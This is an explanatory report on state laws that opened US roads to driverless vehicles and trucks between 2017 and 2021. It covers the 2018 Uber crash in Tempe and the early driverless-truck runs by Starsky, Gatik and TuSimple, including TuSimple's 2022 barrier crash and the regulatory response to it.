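Between 2017 and 2019, Texas, Nevada and Florida passed laws that let vehicles drive on public roads with nobody inside, and Arizona's governor allowed the same by executive order. All four states allowed regular commercial service as well as testing, while Ohio's executive orders covered only testing. Officials were thinking mainly of cars, but they set no weight limit, so the rules also applied to 80,000-pound tractor-trailers.

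### How each state opened its roads

Arizona began with almost no rules. Governor Doug Ducey's Executive Order 2015-09, in force from August 2015, required no application for tests. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a death in Tempe, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the order allowed a vehicle with nobody inside if someone could direct its movement remotely when necessary. The law firm Snell & Wilmer thought the order required a licensed driver in the car, but the passage the firm quoted doesn't place the operator inside the vehicle, so the NTSB's reading seems better.

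When Uber moved its testing to Arizona in December 2016, the state's Department of Transportation advertised that "there are no special permits or licensing required" (*Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, 2016). Ducey had set up an oversight committee, but it met only once or twice, according to Phoenix New Times' *New Rules*.

Texas had no ban on automated vehicles either, and companies had already done limited testing near Dallas and Austin. FleetOwner's *Texas poised to be next to allow autonomous testing* reported that Senator Kelly Hancock, who wrote SB 2205, wanted to clarify what the state expected and who would be liable. His original bill was much narrower than the final law. According to the Senate Research Center's *S.B. 2205*, the original allowed automated driving only for research or testing and required the owner to notify three state agencies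 and put a sign on the back of the vehicle.

Texas legislators dropped all of those limits from the original bill, which would have let a company test an automated truck but required another change in the law before it could sell a freight service. As enacted, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* (2017) covers "any commercial use or operation of automated motor vehicles" and requires no notice to anyone. It passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 137 to 1, and took effect on September 1, 2017.

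Nevada already had detailed rules, so its legislators had to remove some. *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) ended the Department of Motor Vehicles' duties to set minimum safety standards and to restrict testing to particular areas. The department may still write regulations, but they must not "impose additional requirements" on testing or operation. The bill also removed the requirement for a human in the driver's seat of a Level 4 or 5 vehicle, provided the vehicle could reach a minimal risk condition if its system failed.

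When Otto made its unlicensed run in Nevada in 2016, the state required applicants to show 10,000 miles of earlier testing. The current regulations, in the Nevada Administrative Code's *Autonomous Vehicles*, have no such requirement. A company fills in a form, pays $100 plus $12 for each set of test plates, shows it has $5 million of insurance or security, and submits the manufacturer's or developer's own certification that the vehicle meets the law.

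Arizona first required written statements from companies on March 1, 2018, when Governor Doug Ducey signed Executive Order 2018-04. A company running vehicles with nobody inside had to confirm to the state transportation department that its vehicles met federal safety standards or had an exemption, could reach a minimal risk condition, and had the necessary registration and insurance. The department could order a company to stop immediately if it didn't file a statement. However, the NTSB found that the department had no process for checking whether the statements were true.

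Florida followed in 2019. It already allowed automated vehicles, but only with a licensed person as the legal operator. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 311 Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the new law removed that requirement for vehicles designed to work without a human. The law took effect on July 1.

### Naming a legal driver

Traffic laws were written for vehicles with a driver, who must hold a license, obey the speed limit and stay at the scene of a crash. To allow vehicles with no one aboard, a state had to decide who or what would take on those duties.

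In Texas, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the operator while the system is engaged, but "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws. This clause therefore does not decide who pays when a truck injures someone, and courts would still have to settle that under ordinary liability law. The system counts as licensed while it is engaged, and "a licensed human operator is not required" while it is driving.

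In Florida, an engaged automated driving system "shall be deemed to be the operator" whether or not anyone is in the vehicle, under the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing*. This wording alone does not identify which company would have to pay a fine.

Nevada's law treats the automated driving system as performing any physical act that the law requires of a driver. Its definition of "driver" also excludes anyone who only switches on a Level 4 or 5 system, unless that person owns the vehicle. An engineer who sends a truck out of a terminal would therefore not be its driver under the traffic laws. But the state's regulations on automated vehicles still contain an older rule that whoever engages the system is the operator, even if that person is outside the vehicle.

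The Arizona Department of Public Safety's *Law Enforcement Protocol for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) directs police to send any ticket to the vehicle's registered owner. Ducey's staff told Phoenix New Times that a company could also face criminal charges if its vehicle negligently killed someone, just as a person could.

These differences matter more for trucks than for robotaxis, because one company may own the tractor and another the system that drives it. If a freight company's truck speeds while a developer's system is driving, Texas would hold the developer responsible, but an Arizona officer would send the ticket to the freight company.

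### Conditions on the vehicle

Texas required the vehicle to be "capable of operating in compliance" with traffic law and to meet federal safety standards. Nevada and Florida also require vehicles to be capable of obeying traffic law. But none of the four states made a company demonstrate this to an official before its first trip, so a state would usually discover that a system couldn't obey traffic law only after a violation.

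Arizona, Nevada and Florida all require a driverless vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition. Florida's law gives the example of stopping completely and turning on the hazard lights. Texas does not use the term, but it defines an automated driving system as one that can perform "any fallback maneuvers necessary to respond to a failure," which has much the same effect. None of these definitions expressly requires the vehicle to leave the traffic lane. A tractor-trailer stopped in an interstate lane at night could easily cause a fatal crash, while a robotaxi that stops on a city street mostly causes a delay.

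Texas was the only one of the four to require a recording device. According to the House Research Organization's *SB 2205* (2017), an analysis prepared for Texas representatives, the device may record speed, location, steering or braking. The recordings could help investigators after a crash, but the law did not require companies to share them routinely with the state.

Texas legislators disagreed about how much insurance automated vehicles should carry. Supporters of the ordinary minimum argued that an automated vehicle would do no more damage in a crash than one with a human driver. Some critics wanted higher limits because small companies might retrofit vehicles and then be unable to pay for the harm they caused. The supporters' argument also applies to trucks, since the damage depends on the truck's weight and speed, whoever is driving. But small companies might still be unable to pay,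 and retrofitting trucks had been Otto's whole business plan. The final law kept the ordinary minimum.

Nevada requires $5 million of insurance, cash or other security before a company starts testing. Florida raised its requirement to $1 million for driverless ride services but left driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles at the ordinary minimum for their type, even though a truck could do far more damage than a taxi.

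### Keeping cities and agencies out

Texas, Nevada and Florida also barred cities and counties from adding their own rules for automated vehicles. Florida's ban covers any "tax, fee, or other requirement," but local governments can still charge automated vehicles what they charge ordinary ones, and airports and seaports can charge pickup fees. Arizona added a similar ban in 2021, when it turned much of the 2018 order into a statute.

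A trucking company has good reason to want a state ban on local restrictions. A truck between Dallas and Houston passes through many local jurisdictions, and a single town that required a human driver could close the whole route to driverless trucks. But the ban prevents a city from restricting these trucks near a school or at an interchange with a bad crash record, even if its officials know the location better than state officials do.

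In 2017, Texas barred its own agencies from regulating how automated vehicles operate. The Senate Research Center's *S.B. 2205* (2017), an analysis of the final law, notes that the law did not expressly give any state agency new power to make rules. If the law's conditions proved too weak, officials would have to wait for the legislature to change them. The legislature did so in 2025, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* now requires companies to get authorization for commercial trips without a human driver.

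The table compares the rules as the four states first adopted them, with Nevada's later regulations included.

| | Texas, 2017 law | Arizona, 2018 order | Nevada, 2017 law and regulations | Florida, 2019 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | None | None, but company files a statement | Testing certificate and plates, after a check of the paperwork | None |
| Who certifies | No special certificate | Company | Manufacturer, developer or licensed private facility | No special certificate |
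| Human required | No, if the system handles its own failures | No, at Levels 4 and 5 | No, at Levels 4 and 5 | No, if designed to work without one |
| Insurance | Ordinary state minimum | Ordinary state minimum | $5 million for testing | Ordinary minimum for commercial vehicles |
| Crash reporting | Ordinary duties | Ordinary police report | Within 10 business days, for test crashes with injury or over $750 in damage | Owner or vehicle alerts police |
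| Power to suspend | None specific | State can order a company to stop | Fines up to $2,500, with no express power to suspend testing | None specific |
| Truck clause | None | None | Platooning only | Insurance only |

Arizona's powers were somewhat broader than the table shows. According to the Alternative Fuels Data Center, a federal reference site, the 2018 order also provided for suspension if a company broke any applicable law. The 2021 statute set out a procedure for suspensions. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*, the transportation department gathers evidence, asks the owner for information, gives notice that it intends to suspend the vehicle's registration, and holds a hearing. The owner can then go to court.

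### How the laws came to cover trucks

The Texas law applies to any "motor vehicle" with an automated driving system installed, whatever its weight, so it allows driverless tractor-trailers. The House analysis, however, discussed "autonomous cars." General Motors and Waymo testified in favor, and Toyota registered its support. No trucking company, truck developer or drivers' union appears on the witness list.

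Arizona's March 2018 order included no separate conditions for self-driving trucks, although Smart Cities Dive reported at about that time that Uber had just announced a pilot of self-driving cargo trucks in the state. Arizona did not add a clause applying its existing commercial vehicle rules to driverless commercial vehicles until 2021.

Nevada's law refers to trucks only to allow platooning. It exempts linked trucks from the rule against following too closely, and its definition of platooning technology excludes automated driving systems. A driverless truck traveling alone therefore falls under the general rules for automated vehicles. California's rules, by contrast, set a weight limit that excluded heavy trucks until 2026.

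General laws on driverless vehicles also made driverless trucks legal under state law, because trucks are motor vehicles and nothing excluded them. But legislators had not considered whether trucks needed more room to stop, better tires or a safer place to pull over than cars. They left most truck-specific questions to federal rules.

### The death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, less than three weeks after Ducey signed the new order, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a 49-year-old pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety driver in the front seat. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk.

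The NTSB found from the car's data that Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away, but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when that could only lessen the impact, and relied on the safety driver to step in. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

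The safety driver was looking down at a phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had put two people in each car until the fall of 2017, when it moved to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but Uber rarely checked the footage and could not document how often it did so.

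The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor safety culture, the impaired pedestrian's crossing of the road and the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight" also contributed. Arizona's new order would have made no difference, because it required a statement only for vehicles with nobody inside, and Uber always had someone in the car.

The crash involved a car on a city street, but two of its lessons apply to trucks. Detecting a person at 350 feet would be too late for a loaded truck at 65 mph, which needs roughly 600 feet to stop. A safety driver is also useful only when paying attention, which may be even harder during hours of uneventful highway driving than in a city. A state that requires a human in the cab gains little unless it asks how the company trains and monitors that person.

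Truck drivers faced stricter rules than Uber's employee. The Volvo weighed less than 10,001 pounds, so it was not a commercial vehicle under federal rules and its driver needed no commercial license. Uber had never tested the driver for drugs, although its policy called for testing. Federal law would have required a safety driver in a tractor-trailer to hold a commercial license and take drug tests.

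### What changed after the crash

Uber stopped its road tests everywhere the next day, and on March 26 Ducey had the state suspend Uber's permission to test. But by November 2019 Arizona had not changed its requirements, so other developers could still test there under the same rules. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for preventing crashes and dealing with inattentive drivers, and have experts review each application. The 2021 law instead let a company run driverless vehicles after submitting its own statement and a plan for how police and emergency crews should deal with them.

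Pennsylvania responded to the crash by publishing testing guidance in July 2018. Uber had also been testing in Pittsburgh, and the state had no such guidance when the crash happened. Members of the task force that wrote the guidance told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's methods had significantly influenced them. Developers had to describe how they would handle tired or inattentive drivers. For tests above 25 mph, which would include any truck on a highway, they needed either two people in the vehicle or one person with extra training.

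Other states continued to loosen their rules. Ohio opened all its public roads to testing less than two months after the crash, and Florida removed its requirement for a human operator the following year. The crash led Pennsylvania to supervise safety drivers more closely, but Texas, Nevada, Arizona and Florida did not withdraw permission for vehicles with no one aboard.

### Self-certification and permits compared

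Nevada requires a company to have a certificate and special red plates before testing, but the state does not evaluate the vehicle itself. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicles* calls the process self-certification and states that the department "does not test or certify vehicles prior to testing." Officials check that the application is complete, and the manufacturer, the developer or a state-licensed private facility vouches for the vehicle.

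California and Pennsylvania did more to review what companies told them. By 2018, California required a separate permit for each stage of testing and deploying automated cars. A company had to test in controlled conditions first, train its safety drivers and report crashes. To remove the driver, it also had to monitor the car remotely at all times and complete extensive tests in conditions similar to those on its planned roads.

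Pennsylvania's system was voluntary, but all six developers testing there applied, because a permit served as a stamp of approval. Officials asked each developer for more documents or explanations before approving its application. These requests don't show that any of the six was unsafe. In Arizona, a company could have filed a similar statement and begun driving without answering any questions from officials.

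The permits also slowed deployment. By January 2019, California had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver, one for testing without a driver, and none for public use. Waymo held the driverless permit but had not started using it when the NTSB issued its report.

Reviewing documents does not test how a vehicle drives, so a permit does not prove that the vehicle is safe. The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether any state's rules had improved safety. California required developers to report disengagements, which occur when the system or the safety driver ends automated driving. The NTSB noted the criticism that a developer could improve its figures by making the system less likely to hand over control, which might make the car more dangerous.

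### The argument over light rules

Supporters of light rules wanted to let companies test and improve their systems quickly. In the Texas debate, they argued that developers needed certainty about their obligations without "onerous or detrimental requirements," and already had a strong incentive to exceed safety standards to protect their reputations. Some opponents of SB 2205 thought even its few conditions went too far. They argued that the technology might develop in ways nobody foresaw, and that a law written in 2017 could hold it back.

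States also hoped to attract the industry. Yuma News Now's *Governor Ducey updates autonomous vehicle executive order* quotes Ducey as saying that "our policies and priorities must adapt to remain competitive in today's economy." Waymo praised Arizona's support while preparing to launch a driverless ride service around Phoenix. By the time of the crash, Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe and employed 254 people to drive them. But Arizona's dry, warm weather may have drawn companies as much as its rules did.

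The NTSB accepted part of this argument. It acknowledged that a safety standard for finished automated systems would be complex to develop, and that there was no standard way to measure how well a system perceives its surroundings. If a state had set a passing score in 2017, it might well have chosen the wrong one.

The NTSB wanted states to review how a company planned to manage risk during tests, including who would watch the safety drivers and what would happen when the system failed. It did not ask states to set a pass mark. Uber's weaknesses in Tempe were largely in how it managed these risks, and a reviewer could have asked about them without any agreed measure of driving skill. The worry about fixing an unproven standard in law is therefore a good argument against premature technical rules, but a much weaker one against reviewing a company's safety plan before testing starts.

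The National Association of City Transportation Officials agreed with the NTSB and, in *NTSB finds inadequate safeguards in place for self driving vehicle testing*, called for governments to evaluate companies' safety performance before allowing tests on public streets. This mattered particularly to its members because many state laws prevented cities from doing so themselves.

Light rules also left the public with little information. Phoenix New Times reported in 2018 that companies, for competitive reasons, would not disclose how far their cars drove between human interventions. Texas did not require them to report it. *Autonomous Vehicles*, in the Nevada Revised Statutes, requires companies to report certain test crashes to the state, but Nevada's regulations keep the records they submit confidential unless the company agrees to release them or a court orders it. Other developers, researchers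 and neighboring states could therefore learn much less from the testing than the companies could.

### How many states allow driverless trucks

The most recent count of states with lighter frameworks for automated vehicles is "at least 26 states," from Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who heads the automated vehicle practice at the firm Venable. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, published after California announced its new rules in April 2026, contrasts these frameworks with California's permits but does not list the states. The count covers frameworks for automated vehicles in general, and some may exclude heavy trucks, require a human on board or cover only testing.

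Earlier counts of states used different criteria. The 2018 total of 33 included states that had only announced an initiative. The NTSB counted 29 states with some policy on automated driving in June 2019 and 21 with no regulations on testing. Requirements varied widely among the 29, so that figure is not the number of states where a truck could run with no one aboard.

Counting the states that allow driverless trucks requires checking whether each one permits commercial trips with nobody aboard and whether it limits weight. Texas, Arizona, Nevada and Florida would qualify, although Texas now requires state authorization. Trucking Dive also lists Michigan as allowing freight deliveries without a safety driver. Ohio is a doubtful case, and California now has a permit process for driverless freight. States with no law at all are harder to classify. Texas, for example, had no ban before 2017,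 but its legislators still saw a need to clarify the legal position.

The best available figure is therefore about 26 states with broadly permissive rules, plus California under its permit system, but the number that clearly allow commercial driverless trucks could be lower. Companies operate in only some of the states open to them. Wolf told FreightWaves that entering a new state takes a large upfront investment, and in spring 2026 the industry was still concentrated in Texas.

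## The first runs with nobody aboard, 2019 to 2023

Three companies took the safety driver out of trucks on US public roads between 2019 and 2021. Starsky Robotics sent a tractor-trailer 9.4 miles along Florida's Turnpike in June 2019, and TuSimple sent a semi-truck about 80 miles across Arizona in December 2021, both with nobody aboard. In August 2021, Gatik began daily deliveries for Walmart in Arkansas with the driver's seat empty and a person in the passenger seat. In April 2022, a supervised TuSimple truck swerved into a highway barrier. By the end of 2023, Starsky had closed and TuSimple was leaving the US.

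### Starsky on Florida's Turnpike

In *The End of Starsky Robotics*, Seltz-Axmacher (2020) recalled founding the company in 2015 and claimed that a year later it had the first street-legal vehicle paid to do real work with no one at the wheel. Otto made a similar claim for its 2016 beer delivery. Starsky's software drove on the highway, and remote drivers handled the harder parts of a trip.

Starsky began on closed roads. In February 2018, according to The Trucker, it ran a truck at low speed for seven miles in southern Florida. In May 2019, it ran one at 55 mph, its intended highway speed, on a closed part of an expressway near Tampa.

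The public run took place early on June 16, 2019, near Yeehaw Junction in central Florida. CCJ's *Starsky makes truck history with record unmanned run* describes a Volvo tractor pulling an empty trailer out of a rest stop and onto the Turnpike, among ordinary traffic. The remote driver, who had more than 20 years of long-haul experience, sat about 200 miles away in Jacksonville. According to VentureBeat, the driver watched six live camera feeds and a count of data lost in transmission, and steered with a wheel like those sold for video games.

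FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics tests first unmanned autonomous truck on public highway in Florida* reported that the remote driver controlled the truck for about 0.2 miles, at the start and end of the trip. The software drove the other 98 percent, about ten minutes at 55 mph. The remote driver got the truck onto the highway and off it again, and ordered the one lane change. The software therefore mainly had to stay in its lane, keep its distance and change lanes when told to, much as Otto's had done. Unlike Otto's truck, Starsky's had nobody aboard who could take the wheel if the software or the connection to Jacksonville failed.

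Florida's governor had signed the state's new law on driverless vehicles earlier that month, but it didn't take effect until July 1, two weeks after Starsky's run. The company therefore probably relied on the older law, which required a licensed person to be the legal operator. The remote driver could have filled that role.

The company had announced one trip, but VentureBeat opened its report by saying that driverless trucks "are cruising down Florida highways," which suggests a regular operation.

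### Gatik's delivery route in Arkansas

Gatik develops automated box trucks for what retailers call the middle mile, the trip from a warehouse to a store. In Bentonville, Arkansas, its trucks carried customers' orders to a Walmart grocery store from a "dark store," which stocks goods but is closed to shoppers.

Ward (2020), a Walmart executive, wrote that Gatik's trucks had driven more than 70,000 miles in automated mode with a safety driver and would next run without one. The Arkansas Highway Commission approved the driverless runs in December 2020, after 18 months of operation in the city, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Texas and Florida required no advance approval. Gatik removed the safety driver eight months later, in August 2021, and announced the change that November.

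Axios' *Driverless trucks are making daily runs for Walmart* (2021) called these the country's first driverless trucks. However, The Robot Report wrote that a person sat in the passenger seat with access to an emergency brake, and that a chase vehicle followed to help if the system failed. A person who can stop the truck is supervising it, so the service was not driverless in the sense used here. But that person could only stop the truck, so the system had to do all the steering.

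The route was a 7.1-mile round trip, according to The Robot Report. Walmart had described a two-mile route in 2020, so Gatik had probably extended or changed it. Two trucks made four to six trips a day. They ran seven days a week, according to the companies' announcement, *Gatik, Walmart Achieve Fully Driverless Deliveries* (I-Connect007, 2021). If four to six is the total for both trucks, they covered about 28 to 43 miles a day, or 10,000 to 16,000 miles a year.

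Repeating such a short route lets engineers study every intersection on it, and the trucks drove it in a wide range of weather and traffic. But good results on one route are weak evidence about other roads. The trucks were also much lighter than tractor-trailers. Robotics 24/7's *Gatik and Walmart Conduct First Fully Driverless Deliveries in Arkansas Route* puts Gatik's fleet in weight classes 3 to 6, which go up to 26,000 pounds, about a third of what a fully loaded tractor-trailer weighs. A truck that light on local streets can stop in far less distance than a full tractor-trailer on an interstate.

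### TuSimple's night run to Phoenix

TuSimple, founded in 2015, had its headquarters in San Diego and its main test base in Tucson, Arizona. By June 2019, it had more than 50 trucks making three to five paid trips a day in Arizona, according to Business Insider's *A little-known trucking startup just beat Tesla and Waymo to run driverless* (2019). Those trucks carried safety drivers. FreightWaves reported that TuSimple had driven 160,000 supervised miles for the parcel company UPS by the end of 2021.

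On the night of December 22, 2021, a TuSimple truck drove from a rail yard in Tucson to a distribution center in the Phoenix area with nobody aboard. TuSimple (2021) said the truck covered more than 80 miles of city streets and highway, including traffic signals and ramps, and called the trip the first fully autonomous run by a semi-truck on open public roads with no human in the vehicle and no human intervention. Starsky had already run a truck with an empty cab, but a remote driver steered it part of the way, so TuSimple's claim to be first depends on the lack of human intervention.

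According to Transport Topics' *TuSimple Logs First No-Human Road Test*, one vehicle drove about five miles ahead of the truck to look for obstacles, another followed half a mile behind, ready to intervene, and several unmarked police vehicles also accompanied it. At 65 mph, a scout five miles ahead gives more than four minutes' warning of debris or a closed lane, but no warning of a car that cuts in. TuSimple's truck therefore had to handle nearby traffic with less help than Otto's truck in Colorado, which traveled inside a convoy, though traffic was probably lighter at that late hour.

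Arizona's 2021 statute took effect less than three months before TuSimple's run. Under Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, the company had to file a police plan and a written statement beforehand. Transport Topics reported that the state's transportation department and police approved and supervised the run. The statute does not require approval, so TuSimple either sought more official involvement than it needed or described the state's acceptance of its paperwork as approval.

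Cheng Lu, then TuSimple's chief executive, told WBUR (2022) that the company's 100 trucks had driven 6 million miles over six years to prepare for the run, which "demonstrates that we're safe." One 80-mile trip cannot demonstrate that, and the trucks had safety drivers aboard for the 6 million miles.

TuSimple had also planned 500 practice runs before the trip but completed fewer than half of them, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), which drew on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen former employees. The article also reported that the company sent the truck out without telling its own security teams. TuSimple replied that it had gone ahead "after addressing any and all legitimate concerns." People outside the company could not tell from its announcement that it had missed its own target, or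 judge whether 500 runs were necessary.

### Which runs were services

The table compares the three pilots.

| | Starsky, June 2019 | Gatik, from August 2021 | TuSimple, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 9.4 miles | 7.1-mile round trip | About 80 miles |
| Road | Toll highway | Local roads | City streets and Interstate 10 |
| Traffic | Ordinary, early morning | Ordinary, several times a day | Ordinary, at night |
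| Load | Empty trailer | Customers' orders | Apparently no customer freight |
| Person aboard | None | One, with an emergency brake | None |
| Escort | None reported | Chase vehicle | Scout, following vehicle and unmarked police |
| Remote role | Remote driver at both ends | None reported | None reported |
| Legal basis | Probably Florida's older law | State commission's approval | Documents filed under Arizona's 2021 law |
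| Repetitions | One announced trip | Four to six trips a day | One announced trip, then further tests |
| Published | Route, speed and remote driver's share | Route and number of trips | Route and absence of intervention |

Gatik's service carried real orders on a fixed schedule, and Supermarket News distinguished it from "a one-time demonstration." It still needed a person in the truck and a second vehicle behind it. With that many workers per truck, Gatik could hardly have been saving on labor yet, so the service was stronger evidence that the truck was reliable on one route than that the business could work.

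Starsky's run was a single demonstration, but TuSimple followed its own with more tests, and by August 2022 the company said it had driven hundreds of additional miles with nobody aboard. FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe* lists the steps that its founder, Xiaodi Hou, said that month remained before it could start a commercial driverless service. They included running by day as well as by night, adding routes, removing the support vehicles and hauling customers' freight on driverless trips. TuSimple hoped to do all this by the end of 2023.

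### The crash of April 6, 2022

Fifteen weeks after the Phoenix run, another TuSimple truck hit a concrete barrier on Interstate 10 in Tucson. It had a safety driver and a test engineer aboard. TuSimple's internal report, which The Wall Street Journal obtained, and its filing with NHTSA, which Safe Autonomy's *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022) reproduces, give this sequence:

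1. The automated system disengaged while the truck was on the highway. A command to turn left remained stored in it.
2. About two and a half minutes later, the driver and engineer tried to engage the system again. They had not properly rebooted it, and its computer was not ready.
3. The system did not block the attempt. The unit that controls the steering carried out the old command and turned the wheels sharply left at 65 mph.
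4. The truck crossed the next lane and the shoulder. The safety driver took hold of the wheel and steered back, but too late.
5. The left front tire and the bodywork behind it struck the barrier.

The crash injured nobody, but it scuffed the tire and damaged a radar unit. A video on a YouTube trucking channel shows that it came close to being much worse. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the truck narrowly missed a smaller truck.

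In a statement on July 26, quoted by CDLLife, TuSimple said that "a human error occurred" when two operators re-engaged the system without completing the necessary steps, and that the truck scraped a median. A week later, Hou told financial analysts that it was "an incident with a correctable flaw" and took responsibility as chief executive, but still blamed human error. TuSimple later acknowledged that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*.

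TuSimple also told NHTSA that it did not have to report the crash. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes in which an ADS was operating at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, and TuSimple argued that its system was not operating because the attempt to engage it had failed. The company reported the crash anyway, so the crash appears in the federal data. But by that argument, a company could leave out a crash in which its own malfunctioning equipment had steered the truck into a barrier.

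### Why the fault matters more than the damage

At 65 mph, a truck travels about 2.7 miles in two and a half minutes, so the command was probably meant for a stretch of road miles behind the truck. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that a truck should not respond to a command even a couple of hundredths of a second old. At 65 mph, a truck moves about two feet in that time.

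The researchers described three ordinary safeguards, any of which would probably have prevented the crash. The system should have been unable to engage when it was not working properly, to act on the old command, or to turn the wheels so sharply at highway speed. Without these safeguards, one step skipped by a test driver was enough to send TuSimple's truck across a lane of traffic. Such mistakes are predictable, and engineers can design for them.

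After the crash, TuSimple changed its software so that the system could engage only when fully functional, which is the first safeguard. In its public descriptions of the change, the company did not mention checking the age of commands or limiting the sharpness of turns, although it said in 2023 that its review had led to other improvements. Without those two safeguards, an outdated command could still cause a swerve if it reached the steering another way, such as after a computer froze during normal driving.

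On his blog Safe Autonomy, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Philip Koopman similarly criticized how TuSimple managed risk. He asked whether the two people in the cab had a checklist for engaging the system and, if so, why they had not followed it. He argued that people never follow procedures every time and that this fault was too dangerous to leave to a procedure. He called the software change a "technical band-aid" for one kind of failure.

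The crash also showed that a safety driver may not have time to correct a sudden turn at 65 mph, though a human can take over from a system that is drifting slowly out of its lane. Uber's safety driver in Tempe in 2018 was looking at a phone, but the driver in Tucson, by Koopman's account, reacted as quickly as anyone could realistically expect, and the truck still hit the barrier.

A truck with nobody aboard would not have had even that protection. It is unclear whether the truck that drove to Phoenix in December had the same flaw. This sequence was less likely on a driverless trip, because it began with people switching the system back on. But if the truck had steered on an old command that night, the vehicle half a mile behind would have been almost 30 seconds away.

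People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that safety drivers had warned that turning the steering wheel did not always switch the system off, and that managers had dismissed the warnings. John Lindland, formerly TuSimple's top safety official, alleged in a 2021 lawsuit that the company had fired him for refusing to sign off on safety standards it had not met. TuSimple denied his allegations and said that it reviewed employees' concerns. If the steering override was unreliable, TuSimple was depending on safety drivers who could not always take control, though these accounts do not establish that the override failed on April 6.

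In a post on its website, quoted by the Arizona Daily Star, TuSimple said this was the first crash it had been responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing, and that its record was "many times better" than that of trucks driven by people. But a safety driver was aboard for almost all of those miles.

### What federal investigators did

FMCSA wrote to TuSimple on May 26, 2022, to open a "safety compliance investigation." The Drive reported that the agency wanted to determine "the level of safety within your transport operation." Officials from FMCSA and NHTSA visited the company's base in Tucson. The public learned of the crash in June, when NHTSA released its crash data, and of the investigation later that summer.

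On March 2, 2023, TuSimple (2023) announced that FMCSA had closed the case without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened an investigation. FreightWaves described the company as "in the clear," but TuSimple's announcement gave no federal findings about the cause of the crash or the quality of the repair. FMCSA was also applying rules written for companies with human drivers, so a company could comply with all of them and still have a dangerous flaw in its steering software.

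### What Arizona did and could do

TuSimple grounded its automated trucks after the crash and reported it to the Arizona Department of Transportation. Press accounts of the investigation describe no action by the state. In 2018, by contrast, Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing permission eight days after the death in Tempe.

Arizona had required little of TuSimple before the trip. The 2021 statute allows anyone to run an automated vehicle with a licensed driver aboard who can take over, and it requires the police plan and written statement only for driverless vehicles. The state transportation department (ADOT) does have a form for supervised testing, *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*, on which a company affirms that its vehicles can obey traffic law.

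The state also could not use its power to order a company off the road immediately, because that power applies only when a company running driverless vehicles has failed to file its documents. The statute has a slower procedure for suspending unsafe vehicles, but Arizona Revised Statutes' *§ 28-9708* (2022) excludes any vehicle that falls under the state's motor carrier chapter. According to Arizona Legislature's *28-5201. Definitions*, that chapter covers commercial vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more in interstate commerce and 26,001 pounds or more within the state. The procedure therefore excludes almost every automated tractor-trailer.

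The statute still let Arizona use its ordinary powers over commercial trucks. But those powers were designed for trucks in general, and a software fault like TuSimple's is hard to find in a roadside inspection. Even if the special procedure had covered trucks, officials would have had to show that the vehicle was "not in safe mechanical condition," and old data in a computer probably would not have counted. TuSimple could also have avoided suspension under that procedure by certifying that it had fixed the problem.

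The state had no expert body to review the repair. Ducey's oversight committee had become an informal team that shares information but does not decide on applications, according to Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix may get Tesla robotaxis an expert calls ‘completely defective’*. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2813* (2021) had also barred state agencies from adopting "unreasonable or unduly burdensome" rules for automated vehicles. In September 2025, more than three years after the crash, *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona* (Abruzzo, 2025), a presentation for the transportation department, still listed reporting requirements as a possible future law.

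### Why the companies left

Starsky was the first to close, in early 2020. Its founder, Seltz-Axmacher, mainly blamed timing. He wrote that artificial intelligence had improved more slowly than developers promised and that investors had lost interest. Slow technical progress had thus contributed to the lack of money that closed the company. Starsky had designed its trucks around human help, and Seltz-Axmacher still thought that approach was right when the money ran out.

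TuSimple's business was still tiny in the second quarter of 2022, with revenue of $2.6 million and an operating loss of $110.7 million. But it held about $1.16 billion in cash at the end of June, $81 million less than three months earlier. At that rate, the money would have lasted more than three years.

In March 2022, a few weeks before the crash, Hou told CNBC that there were "no unconquered technical challenges on the table." The crash made that hard to believe. TuSimple had gone public in April 2021 at a valuation of $8.5 billion, and some analysts worried that companies like it would put quick results for investors ahead of public safety.

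Hou replaced Lu as chief executive in March 2022. The independent directors fired Hou at the end of October. Ten days later, Hou and his co-founder Mo Chen, whose shares carried extra votes, removed those directors and brought Lu back. In December, the company laid off about 350 people, a quarter of its staff.

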